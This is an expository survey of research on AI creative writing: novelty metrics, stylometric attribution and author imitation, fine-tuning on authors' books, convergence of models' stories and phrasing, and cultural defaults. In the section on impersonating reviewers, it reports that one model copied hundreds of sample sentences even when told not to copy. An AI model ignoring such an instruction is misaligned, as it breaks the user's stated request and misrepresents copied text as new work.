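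Unusual wording also seems riskier for models than for human authors. In the OLMo passages, the more novel an expression was, the less likely the writers were to think it suited its context. The human fiction showed no such relationship. A small follow-up with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 gave similar but inconclusive results. GPT-5 described someone praying "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a phrase with very high n-gram novelty that didn't suit its context. The odds that a writer judged an expression creative were about half as high for these two models as for the human authors, but each model supplied only five passages.

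In the same research, Saakyan and colleagues used the Creativity Index to predict whether experts would prefer a literary imitation by a trained writer or one by a model, and it did better than chance. This may show only that the index can detect machine writing, which Lu and colleagues found it did unusually well. If the experts mostly preferred the human version, the index could beat chance just by detecting which version was the model's.

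In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) tested the index on newer models and without such pairs. They collected 100 stories by Reddit users and 100 by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. Readers rated each story's creativity without knowing its source. The correlation between their ratings and the Creativity Index was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relationship. Readers gave the models' stories an average of 3.27 out of 5 and the human ones 3.16, a difference that was not significant.

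Most of these human authors were not professionals, so the result does not contradict the gap that Lu and colleagues found. The web corpus is also not well suited to this test. A story already in it would score close to zero however good it was, while a phrase that a recent model had learned from newer pages could be counted as original.

*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on eight creative tasks, with the Creativity Index among its measures. Novelty scores often had a weak or negative correlation with other scores, including those for quality. Novelty scores also do not measure whether a model gives the same new phrase to everyone who asks.

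Using another model as the judge has not solved the problem. In Saakyan and colleagues' test, GPT-5's counts of original expressions predicted the experts' preferences slightly better than the Creativity Index did. But the model that Tutone and colleagues used as a judge gave all 100 machine-written stories full marks for creativity.

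## How models imitate and mix writing styles

A pastiche of Dickens can be recognisable as Dickens and still score well on the Creativity Index, because its sentences are new. Researchers study this kind of borrowing by measuring habits that recur throughout an author's work.

### Burrows's Delta

Style, in this sense, is a set of habits of wording that persist when a writer changes subject, such as how often she uses "upon" or how long her sentences are. The measurement of such habits is called stylometry. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, define style by separating what authors tend to write about from how they would express any given content. If c stands for the content, then:

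P(text | author) = Σ P(c | author) × P(text | c, author), summed over every possible c

An author's subject and style are hard to separate because we only see finished texts, which combine them. A program that identifies Herman Melville by the word "whale" has learned his subject, and may fail on a story he set in an office.

Burrows's Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows published in 2002, reduces this problem by counting only very common words. It works as follows:

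1. The researcher lists the most frequent words in a collection of texts by many authors. The list usually has a hundred words or more, mostly function words such as "the" and "of", which appear whatever the subject.
2. For each word, the researcher finds its rate in the disputed text and in each candidate's known work.
3. The researcher turns each rate into a z-score by subtracting the collection's average rate and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rate usually varies between texts.
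4. Delta is the average difference between the two sets of z-scores, ignoring plus and minus signs. For n words, a disputed text T and an author A:

Delta(T, A) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(T) − zᵢ(A)|

A small Delta means similar habits. Here is an invented example with three words, in which the rates are per thousand words:

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Author A | Author B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
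| the | 60 | 8 | 68 | 64 | 52 |
| and | 30 | 5 | 25 | 27.5 | 35 |
| upon | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The z-scores are +1, −1 and +2 for the disputed text, +0.5, −0.5 and +1 for Author A, and −1, +1 and −1 for Author B. Delta is therefore (0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67 for Author A and (2 + 2 + 3)/3 ≈ 2.33 for Author B, so A is the more likely author. The disputed text differs from A's work by four uses of "the" per thousand words and by only half a use of "upon", but the difference in "upon" adds twice as much to Delta because the rate of "upon" normally varies little.

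Delta always picks a nearest candidate, even when the real author isn't on the list. It also needs long texts, since a word that appears on average once per thousand words will often be missing from a 300-word email. Studies of emails and reviews therefore tend to use software trained on many examples to recognise authors.

### One small model per author

A language model can learn an author's habits without anyone listing them. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch for each of eight authors: Jane Austen, L. Frank Baum, Charles Dickens, F. Scott Fitzgerald, Herman Melville, Ruth Plumly Thompson, Mark Twain and H. G. Wells. Each model learned from 643,041 tokens of its author's books, with one book held back. They stopped training every model at the same loss, then measured how well each one predicted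 the held-back books.

In ten repetitions with different books and samples, the model trained on an author's other books always predicted that author's held-back book best.

The method also worked on a real dispute. The fifteenth book in the *Oz* series originally appeared under Baum's name, but scholars now attribute it to Thompson, who continued the series. The model trained on Thompson's *Oz* books predicted this book better than the model trained on Baum's. Both writers set their books in Oz, so subject matter is unlikely to explain the result. Comparing the two models also identified the right author for one non-Oz book by each writer.

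Stropkay and colleagues then masked parts of the text and trained new models on what was left. Models trained only on the content words reliably distinguished six of the eight authors. Those trained only on the function words distinguished five, and those trained only on the sequence of parts of speech distinguished three. Models therefore seem to learn an author's favourite subjects as well as their habits of grammar. The experiment tested only recognition, but a model uses the same probabilities to write.

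### How a prompt changes the probabilities

A large model has learned from a vast number of authors, so a prompt to imitate one of them has to bring out that author's habits. If the user names Dickens, the model can draw on his novels, criticism and other people's parodies. The model has probably seen little or nothing by a user's colleague, so a prompt to imitate the colleague has to include samples. A request to mix two styles requires the model to follow two sets of habits that may conflict.

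In each case the prompt becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token. A simplified formula treats the result as a weighted average of two sets of probabilities:

P(next token) ≈ w × P(next token | author's habits) + (1 − w) × P(next token | default manner)

A real model does not store each author separately, so w stands for how strongly the prompt evokes a particular author. Suppose an author writes "upon" in 40% of the places where "on" would also fit, and the model does so in 2% by default. With w at 0.6, the model writes "upon" in 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 2%, or about 25%, of those places. That is about twelve times its usual rate but well below the author's. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word, would remove the habit altogether because "on" is still more likely each time.

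When a model imitates an author, a few sentences in that author's style make further ones more likely, while a stock phrase makes the model's default style more likely to return. Assistants have a strong default because post-training rewarded a similar style across all kinds of requests, and models from different companies partly share it. A prompt changes the model's input but not the weights that post-training shaped.

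### Whitman, Wordsworth, Trump and Obama

*Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) tested how three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) imitated the poets Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth and the politicians Donald Trump and Barack Obama. The prompts gave only a name and a topic. Each model wrote 300 poems for each poet and 3,000 tweets for each politician. The study then tested whether a classifier trained on both imitations and originals could distinguish them.

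The classifier was right 90–97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was least accurate on GPT-4o's imitations of Wordsworth. A second classifier used only eight measurements, such as reading difficulty and emotional tone, and was right 84–96% of the time. Reading difficulty was the least useful of the eight, so the models had apparently matched that aspect of the originals fairly well.

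The imitations were much further off in emotional tone. On a scale where higher means more cheerful, Obama's real tweets had a median of 20, while the imitations had medians between 78 and 97. Trump's real tweets also had a median of 20, but GPT-4o's imitations were far too cheerful, at 76, and Gemini's were far too angry, at 3. When imitating Wordsworth, all three models greatly exaggerated the signs of personal disclosure.

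The imitations were also often more predictable than the originals. All three models' tweets had lower perplexity than the real ones. But Claude's poems were about as unpredictable as the poets' own, so imitations don't always have lower perplexity.

The results for tweets are less reliable than those for poems. Alsadhan took the topics for the imitation poems from the real poems, but limited the imitation tweets to economics and healthcare. The real tweets seem to have covered more subjects, which may have helped the classifiers. A classifier trained on hundreds of imitations also has a much easier task than a reader who sees only one.

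### Imitating ordinary people

How well models imitate people who aren't famous depends heavily on the kind of writing. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave models five samples by one of 400 authors and a summary of another text by the same person, then asked them to write that text in the author's style. Attribution software trained on the real authors' writing then ranked the likely writers. The table shows how often the software placed the intended author in its top five, for the four models that the team also tested without samples.

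| Kind of text | Candidate authors | Real text | Imitation from five samples | Summary only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 50 | 95% | 87–93% | 84–88% |
| Emails | 150 | 80% | 56–62% | 27–29% |
| Blogs | 100 | 96% | 38–44% | 16–20% |
| Forum posts | 100 | 90% | 26–36% | 19% |

The figures for news are high, but the samples added only two to seven percentage points. The last column shows that the models did almost as well without seeing any of the journalist's writing, because each journalist covers particular topics and the summary revealed the topic. The samples made the most difference for emails, perhaps partly because they showed a person's usual greetings and sign-offs.

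Which of the two informal genres models imitate better depends on the test. When different software checked whether an imitation and the original had the same author, 50–66% of forum posts passed, but only 17–21% of blogs did.

Increasing the number of samples from two to ten barely improved the results. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text worsened them, and for emails the top-five rate fell from 69% to 36% in a smaller follow-up test. Wang, Tripto and colleagues suggest that samples on one topic show less of a writer's range.

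Newer models had similar trouble in a stricter test, except for one that copied. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, chose 100 Amazon reviewers whose style was unusually consistent. They gave six models three reviews by each person and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. Software converted each text into a list of numbers, designed so that texts by the same person get similar lists. An imitation succeeded if its distance from the samples was below the threshold that best separated pairs of real reviews by the same person from pairs by different people.

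Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 29% of the time with a simple prompt and 36% with a detailed one. The other five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 0–3% of the time. These reviewers should have been easy to imitate, since the study also found that models imitated consistent writers more successfully. An unusual style made no reliable difference.

Gupta and Ishihara then checked for copied sentences. With the simple prompt, 743 sentences in Gemini's reviews were identical to sentences in the samples. The number was 690 with the detailed prompt, even though it included an instruction not to copy. Gemini also adapted sentences, for example by replacing "fitbit" with "the developers" in one reviewer's "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part". Much of Gemini's lead therefore came from reusing the samples.

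People repeat themselves too. The researchers compared one half of each person's reviews with the other half and found 58 identical sentences. The other five models produced fewer matches with the samples, between 1 and 47. Favourite phrases are part of a personal style, so telling a model not to copy may make its imitation less faithful.

The models also kept some writing habits of their own. A classifier that used only word frequencies correctly identified whether a review came from a person or from a particular one of the six models about 87% of the time. An imitation that software rejects could still deceive a relative or colleague who reads a message quickly.

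### Readers' preferences after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on an author's books changes the weights, so the author's habits can become the model's default. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared this method with prompting. They paid 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors. The writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain.

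In the first part of the study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. In the second, the team bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o for each. They split each author's books into passages, had GPT-4o describe each passage, and trained that author's copy to turn the descriptions back into the author's text. They left out from the training data the passages that the writers had been asked to emulate.

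The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. To assess style, readers also saw the author's original passage. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no preference, above 1 means a preference for the AI, and below 1 means a preference for the human writer.

| AI method | Readers | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
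|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Trained writers | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Prompting | General readers | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| Fine-tuning | Trained writers | 8.16 | 1.87 |
| Fine-tuning | General readers | 16.65 | 5.42 |

Trained writers strongly preferred excerpts by their colleagues to those from prompted models, but they preferred excerpts from fine-tuned models to their colleagues' work for style and, less strongly, for the quality of the prose. General readers thought even the prompted excerpts were better written than the human ones. Detection software flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, so fine-tuning seems to have removed much of the models' default style. Clichés accounted for some of the readers' dislike of the prompted excerpts.

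Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that a human manuscript of that length would cost $25,000, which makes the AI text 99.7% cheaper. At $75 per 450 words, the human cost would be about $17,000, but this barely changes the comparison. More seriously, the AI figures exclude the planning and editing needed to turn raw output into a novel.

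The experiment provides little evidence about whole books, because a 450-word excerpt doesn't need a plot that holds together for 300 pages. The results for fine-tuned models also depend on just 30 AI excerpts, one per author, each compared with three human ones. Having hundreds of readers makes the judgments of those excerpts more precise, but it doesn't show how much a model's next attempt might differ.

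The two sides also had different information in the second part, where the models learned from an author's complete works and the writers had 20 excerpts. A novelist who had spent a year reading the books might have done better. The passages the writers produced were themselves imitations, so the study does not show that readers prefer AI to Margaret Atwood or Kazuo Ishiguro. Readers might also choose differently if they knew a machine had written the text. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their blind test cannot settle this. They cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI text, a much narrower margin than in their study.

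The team describes the fine-tuned writing as non-verbatim, and its checks found no copied passages and little wording shared with the originals. That holds for these 30 excerpts but may not hold for the method in general, because Liu and colleagues used nearly the same training task to recover long passages of novels from GPT-4o.

Wang, Lau and colleagues try to reduce such copying by keeping an author's usual content out of the training. A language model first rewrites the author's passages as plain statements. The team trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on these statements and identifies the internal signals it responds to most. They then suppress those signals and train a second adapter on the original passages, so it has to rely more on style. They report closer imitation and less memorisation than with earlier methods. The method assumes that the plain statements have no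 style, but the model that writes them has its own.

### Mixing two styles

Few studies directly test whether a model can blend the styles of two named authors on request. The closest work, *AuthorMix* (Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), combines styles in order to rewrite text in the style of a single new author, using only 16 short examples of that author's writing. The researchers trained an adapter for each of ten other authors with plenty of surviving text, then combined the adapters of those whose style was closest to the new author's.

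The combination is a weighted sum. At each layer of the model:

change to the weights = m₁ × adapter 1 + m₂ × adapter 2 + … + mₖ × adapter k

The numbers m₁ to mₖ can differ from layer to layer, and a negative number suppresses an author's influence in that layer. The team found them by reinforcement learning, rewarding rewrites that were close to the new author's style and kept the original meaning. This took less than an hour per author. The method beat all the other methods tested on a score combining style and meaning, including GPT-5.1 with the 16 examples in its prompt. Training optimized this same score, but the team reports that human judges and separate measures supported the result.

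*AuthorMix* shows that a weighted sum of several authors' adapters can produce a usable style. Because the aim was to sound like one other person, it doesn't show that a reader would notice the styles that were combined. Thillainathan and colleagues also mention an earlier system, StyleRemix, that combined adapters for separate features of style to disguise who had written a text.

A deliberate blend would be difficult to measure with Delta. In the invented example, a text exactly halfway between Authors A and B would have z-scores of −0.25, +0.25 and 0, and a Delta of 0.83 from each. A bland text with average rates for all three words would have a Delta of 0.67 from A and 1.0 from B. The two texts look much alike because opposite habits cancel out when averaged. Delta also cannot distinguish a blend from a text that alternates between A's sentences and B's, since the overall word rates would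 be the same. A convincing test would need readers who know both authors well, separate imitations of each author, and a version in the model's default style for comparison.

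## Whether models converge on the same stories and phrasing

Tutone and colleagues had readers rate stories one at a time, and the models' stories scored about as well for creativity as those of Reddit users. Ratings of single stories cannot show whether a model would write much the same story for the next person who asked. Researchers call a loss of variety across many texts homogenisation. It can occur within one model, when repeated requests bring similar answers, between models, when different companies' products give similar answers, or in people's writing, when many writers take help from the same few models.

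A model can write good stories that are too much alike, because developers mostly reward answers one at a time. Suppose readers would rate three possible openings 7.2, 7.1 and 7.0 on average. Training that rewards the better-rated answer favours the first opening every time, and the reward does not count variety. Someone who asks for one story loses almost nothing if the model always uses that opening. Only someone who reads many answers, such as a teacher marking thirty essays, will notice the repetition.

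### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4, such as for a motto or a product description. They then had more than 70 models each answer 100 of these requests 50 times, and reported results for 25 of them in detail.

To compare answers, the team used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is:

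similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of their lengths. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common. The team averaged the similarity over all 1,225 pairs of the fifty answers. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, even though the sampling settings allowed plenty of randomness. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

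Answers from different models were also close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Some also used the same wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. Two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto, which is less surprising because they belong to the same family.

In one of the paper's examples, 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, their answers formed two groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". The paper also tested min-p sampling, a decoding rule meant to increase variety, but 61.2% of pairs of responses still had a similarity above 0.8.

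### What the re-evaluation changed

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) challenged three parts of this case. It used answers from 15 newer models and many of the original answers, which Jiang and colleagues had shared.

They first checked whether the metaphors fall into two groups. A two-dimensional plot of the embeddings kept only 25–41% of the variation in their data, so they had a language model read each answer and note what it compared time to. Among 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and only 3.3% weaving. In the newer models' answers, the river's share was 80.5%. The two-group description is wrong, and the river looks more dominant than it did before.

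Schaeffer and colleagues emphasise the many rarer metaphors alongside the river, which they take as a sign that alternatives are within easy reach. Their own figures weaken this point. They calculate an effective number of metaphors, which is the number of equally common metaphors that would give the same variety:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of metaphor i. The effective number of metaphors was 6.23 for the newer models, but 132 of the 750 answers listed several metaphors, and most of those came from five models. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number was 1.86 and the river's share was 85.1%. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics tested, so it was a favourable example for the original argument.

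Their second objection is to the comparison with answers to unrelated requests. Any two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a length and tone, so they will look similar beside answers about something else. A fairer comparison uses two answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% were above 0.8. The original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the answers do converge somewhat, but much less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests. One version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that the unrelated pairs are "not a matched baseline".

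The third dispute is about remedies. Schaeffer and colleagues quote a passage that calls for solutions "at the model training level", while another version of the quoted paper presents training as one part of a wider approach. We can infer little about other remedies from the failure of min-p sampling, and earlier human ratings give no sign that min-p increases variety at all. Schaeffer and colleagues instead tried five new wordings of the request, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling images. Under the strongest wordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be chance, and the team did not check whether the new metaphors were good. Better prompts can evidently make a model give its most common answer less often,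 but nobody has shown that they add many new ideas.

Both teams agree on the basic measurement. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 within the newer models, close to the original result. Neither team knows how similar people's answers would be. The river has been a common metaphor for time since Heraclitus, and many people might choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting human answers online but stopped because they suspected most submissions came from language models.

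### Models and people choosing one word

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) uses a simpler test that avoids embeddings and includes a human comparison. It asked 105 models for a one-word example from each of 95 categories, with requests such as "name a tree" and "name a tool", and also asked them to "pick a word". Each model answered every request eight times. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer made up 95% of those for tools. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

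For 20 of the categories, psychologists had recorded around 2004 which examples American students named first. The models' top answer made up 69% of their answers on average, compared with 36% for the students' top answer, and the models were more concentrated in 18 categories. Only 31% of the students named oak as their first tree. When Parikh gave each model a single vote, the effective number of answers across 14 categories was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The tasks differed, since the students had listed as many examples as they could, and one-word answers are very different from stories. Still, the gap is large, and the metaphor studies lack this kind of comparison.

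The students' answers were much more uniform than the models' in one category, countries. Sixty-six percent of the students named their own country, the United States, which the models named in two of 820 answers.

Asking models for something unusual changed which answers were most common, but the models still converged. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. The request did add variety, producing 12 different fruits instead of four.

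### Ten models against Reddit's writers

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compares whole plots. It uses 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post ideas and others write stories from them. The human stories were popular ones of 200–300 words, in pairs posted within 15 minutes of each other to limit copying between writers. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, wrote two stories for each prompt.

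Thennal and Hatzel showed annotators a reference story and two others from the same prompt, and asked which of the two had a plot closer to the reference. When one model wrote the reference and the choice was between a person's story and a different model's, annotators chose the model's story 91% of the time. The annotators judged only 100 sets of stories, so the researchers used software for the full comparison. The software agreed with the human judgments 82% of the time.

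In the full comparison, the software often had to pick whether a reference story was closer to another story from the same source or to one from elsewhere. For most of the larger models, it picked the same model's other story 80–90% of the time. When the reference was written by a person, it picked the other human story only 31% of the time, so a person's story was usually closer to some model's version than to another person's.

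That result makes sense if models write a kind of average story. Imagine human stories as points scattered along the edge of a circle, with the model's story at the centre. Every human story is one radius from the model's, but two random human stories are about 1.27 radii apart on average. The model's story can therefore resemble each human story more than human stories resemble one another on average.

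The comparison is unfair to models in one respect, because the two human stories had different authors while the two model stories came from the same model. Two stories by one Reddit user might also be alike. But this cannot explain why stories by different companies' models resembled each other so strongly.

Thennal and Hatzel also showed the models all the earlier stories in their group and asked for a story as different from them as possible. The new stories were still much closer to other models' stories than to people's. Raising the temperature made a clear difference only for a version of OLMo that had been trained on example answers but had not gone through the later stages of post-training.

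### Elias, Elara and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models using requests as plain as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one word from a set of 11. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% and a character named Elias in 26.5%, and the names Mara and Elara were also common. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of contemporary novels. Because these requests left every choice to the model, they probably produced more repetition than detailed requests would.

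Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, gave 20 models more to work with. Each story had to include five objects or ideas shown as pictures or listed in words, and the models wrote in English, Spanish, French and German. The team measured the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name. If name i occurs cᵢ times among N characters, the chance is:

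Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The chance that two characters picked at random share a name averaged 7.3% across the models. If 20 of 100 characters were called Elara and the other 80 all had different names, it would be (20 × 19)/(100 × 99), or 3.8%. Few of the names the models used most are popular with parents. Leo is an exception in French, where it is the most common name for both the models' characters and newborns, but it accounted for 16.6% of the characters and 0.7% of births.

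Telling a model to avoid clichéd names did not help. Banning its 20 most common names helped, but other names then became common, such as Hemlock in stories by Google's Gemma. The most effective method was to have the model write the story with blanks for the names and then suggest five sets of names. A program then chose a set whose names had not come up often before.

| Method | Chance that two characters share a name | Part of that chance due to new favourites | English names found in US birth records |
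|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 7.3% | about 0.3% | 52% |
| Ban on 20 favourite names | 1.6% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Blanks filled by a program that tracks names | 0.4% | 0.4% | 44% |

In Mozo Quesada and colleagues' figures, banning names removes more than three quarters of the repetition, though they say that bans displace it instead of removing it. The bigger drawback is that the model starts to invent names no real person has. Changing the names also leaves the plot the same, and Elias the lighthouse keeper would be much the same character if he were called Fitzwilliam.

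### Plots in Chinese web fiction

Most of this research uses English, but Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Convergence or Imitation?*, studied Chinese web novels, which appear online in instalments and rely heavily on familiar plot devices. They adapted the Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp's 1928 scheme, which breaks folk tales into 31 recurring plot steps such as a prohibition, a struggle and a return. Their version has 34 steps and is based on 100 novels in five genres, including romance, time travel and xianxia (fantasy about people who train to become immortal). One step is the arrival of a "golden finger", which gives the hero an unfair advantage.

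The team then had three Chinese models continue the same story excerpt five times each. All five of Doubao's continuations followed almost the same path. They set a scene, revealed bad news and had the hero receive information. After a fight or a loss of memory, a benefactor appeared and the hero responded, usually gaining a new power. DeepSeek's continuations varied more but tended to move from conflict to the outcome of a battle.

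This evidence is suggestive but thin. Fifteen continuations of one text cannot show whether models are more repetitive in romance than in fantasy, despite the phrase "genre-specific homogeneity" in the paper's subtitle. The genre comparison covers only the human novels, and the team did not ask people to continue the same text. Ma and colleagues attribute the repetition to models' failure to understand plot steps, because the best models labelled only 36% of them correctly in a short test. But a novelist might also fail to label plot steps with 34 technical categories and still write a varied plot.

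### Post-training or the base model

Two papers from 2026 trace convergence to different stages of training. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares four saved versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model: the base model and three from successive stages of post-training. All four share the same pretraining, so any difference between them must come from post-training or from how the researchers prompted them.

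The team cut off human stories, mostly from *The New Yorker*, partway through and had each version write the rest. For each continuation, they measured how much the topic changed from one sentence to the next, then divided the standard deviation of these changes by their mean. A high value means that the topic changes little in some parts of the story and a lot in others. They also measured how much the style varied from story to story.

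| Writer | Unevenness of topic jumps | Variation in style (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.105 | 1.00 |
| Base model | 0.096 | 6.03 |
| After example answers | 0.089 | 0.84 |
| After pairs of better and worse answers | 0.081 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.081 | 0.52 |

The share of sentences expressing conflict also fell, from 47% in the base model's continuations to 7.5% in the final model's, compared with about 20% in the human continuations. Post-training also reduced the differences between kinds of fiction. *New Yorker* stories had much more conflict, surprise and curiosity than stories from a public website, but the final model's continuations of the two were nearly alike.

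The base model's style varied six times as much as a human writer's, so post-training did not simply take away a humanlike level of variety. The drop from 6.03 to 0.84 is also hard to interpret, because the base model received only the story while the later versions were told to continue it. The next drop, from 0.84 to 0.49, does not have this problem and is good evidence that training on people's or models' preferences reduces variety. Li and colleagues did not test whether readers notice the difference.

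Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that post-training mostly reveals preferences the base model already had. They changed the training data and prompts instead of only comparing models from finished training stages. In one experiment, they trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of which used the five topics they planned to test. The examples taught the model how to answer a request for a metaphor, but not which metaphor to use for those topics. The model still favoured one comparison for four of the five.

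Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When they added the model's existing favourite, it rose to 48–92% of the answers, while the sixth favourite made up only 1–12%. An absurd metaphor, time as a sandwich, did not catch on at first but took hold once the data contained five to seven copies. The researchers' conclusion that this stage can amplify convergence but not introduce it is therefore too strong.

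The other experiment involved no training. Base models given the start of a sentence, "time is", completed it in widely varying ways. When "Sure! Happy to help." came before it, 87% of Llama's completions compared time to a river, and 85% of OLMo 3's compared it to a thief. Those few polite words were enough to make the completions uniform, like an assistant's. The preference for these metaphors may not come from human writing, though, because pretraining data can already include instructions and chatbots' answers.

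The census offers a way to reconcile the two papers. Parikh found that base models already ranked the 105 models' most common answer first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. Training on example answers did not raise that percentage, but it made the models give that answer far more often. In OLMo 3.1 32B, its share of answers rose from 23% to 54%, and later training stages added little.

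Training after pretraining can cause most of a model's monotony even when it preserves the order of preferences learned in pretraining. Suppose a base model gives three metaphors probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If later training has the effect of raising each to the fourth power and rescaling the results to add up to 100%, they become 87%, 11% and 2%.

Some favourites don't fit this account. The OLMo base model never picked "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but the version trained on example answers picked it 14% of the time. The names Elias and Elara are rare in web fiction but more common in the stories used for post-training. Hamilton and Mimno found at least one of their 11 words in 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data. The share was 3% in the example answers, 8% in the preferred answers of the next stage and 11% in the reinforcement-learning data. Hamilton and Mimno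 suggest that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and sexual content, which leaves the harmless lighthouse stories. Testing this would require training a model without those stories.

The tastes of the people who rate models' answers may also matter. Li and colleagues cite researchers who argue that these raters systematically prefer familiar text. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer in a set, then compared the average ratings with scores from reward models, the kind of software used to score a language model's answers during training. The scores and ratings agreed less on answers that people rated as similarly good, so reward models may score one of several equally good answers above the others. Some of this drop in agreement is statistical, because correlations usually shrink when ratings span a narrower range.

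The amount of convergence varies between models. Two DeepSeek models built on the same base gave different top answers in 40 of Parikh's 96 categories. The later model's answers were among the most varied of all 105 models, mainly because it sampled more widely.

### People who write with a model's help

Experiments suggest that some of a model's repetitiveness carries over into what people write with it, even though they can reject or rewrite its suggestions. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, in which AI help improved individual stories but made the stories more alike as a group. They also cite a study from the same year by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, which found that people's texts became less varied in wording and content when they wrote with an instruction-tuned model. In other research that Parikh describes, people who used a model to generate ideas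 did not notice that their ideas had become more alike.

An individual writer has little reason to turn down a model's help, because it improves their story, while the loss of variety affects the whole collection. If 100 writers each took one character's name from the same model, they would form 4,950 pairs. At the average rate of 7.3%, about 360 of those pairs would share a name. With the program that tracks names across stories, about 20 would. Writers who used different models or changed the name would share fewer.

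## Whose customs and values a model reflects

Character names and plots are only some of the defaults in a model's writing. If a user asks for a wedding scene and names no country, the scene will still include particular clothes and food, and perhaps guests' opinions about divorce. Researchers often call all of this cultural bias, but it raises two separate questions. The first is whether a model can accurately describe a society's customs, such as what people there eat for dinner. The second is whether its answers to questions about God, authority or abortion resemble the answers that people in that society give. A foreign anthropologist may know a village's marriage rules in detail and share none of its beliefs. Similarly, a model may describe a society's customs accurately but give different answers about values from the people who live there.

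### What the neighbour eats

The most detailed study of customs, *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024), compares a model's answers with its training corpus. It used OLMo-7B, an early model from the Allen Institute for AI, because anyone can search its corpus, Dolma. The researchers had the model complete openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, he probably likes to eat". They collected 300 completions about food and 300 about clothing for each of 110 cultures, mostly nationalities. A third of the openings used "he", a third "she" and a third "my neighbor". Another model then listed the foods and garments in the completions.

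The team's method, MEMOED, estimates which of these items came from a link in the corpus between the item and the culture. For Japan and miso soup, it finds the documents that mention both and checks how far each document is about Japan:

document signal-to-noise ratio = log₂ (mentions of the target culture / mentions of all other cultures)

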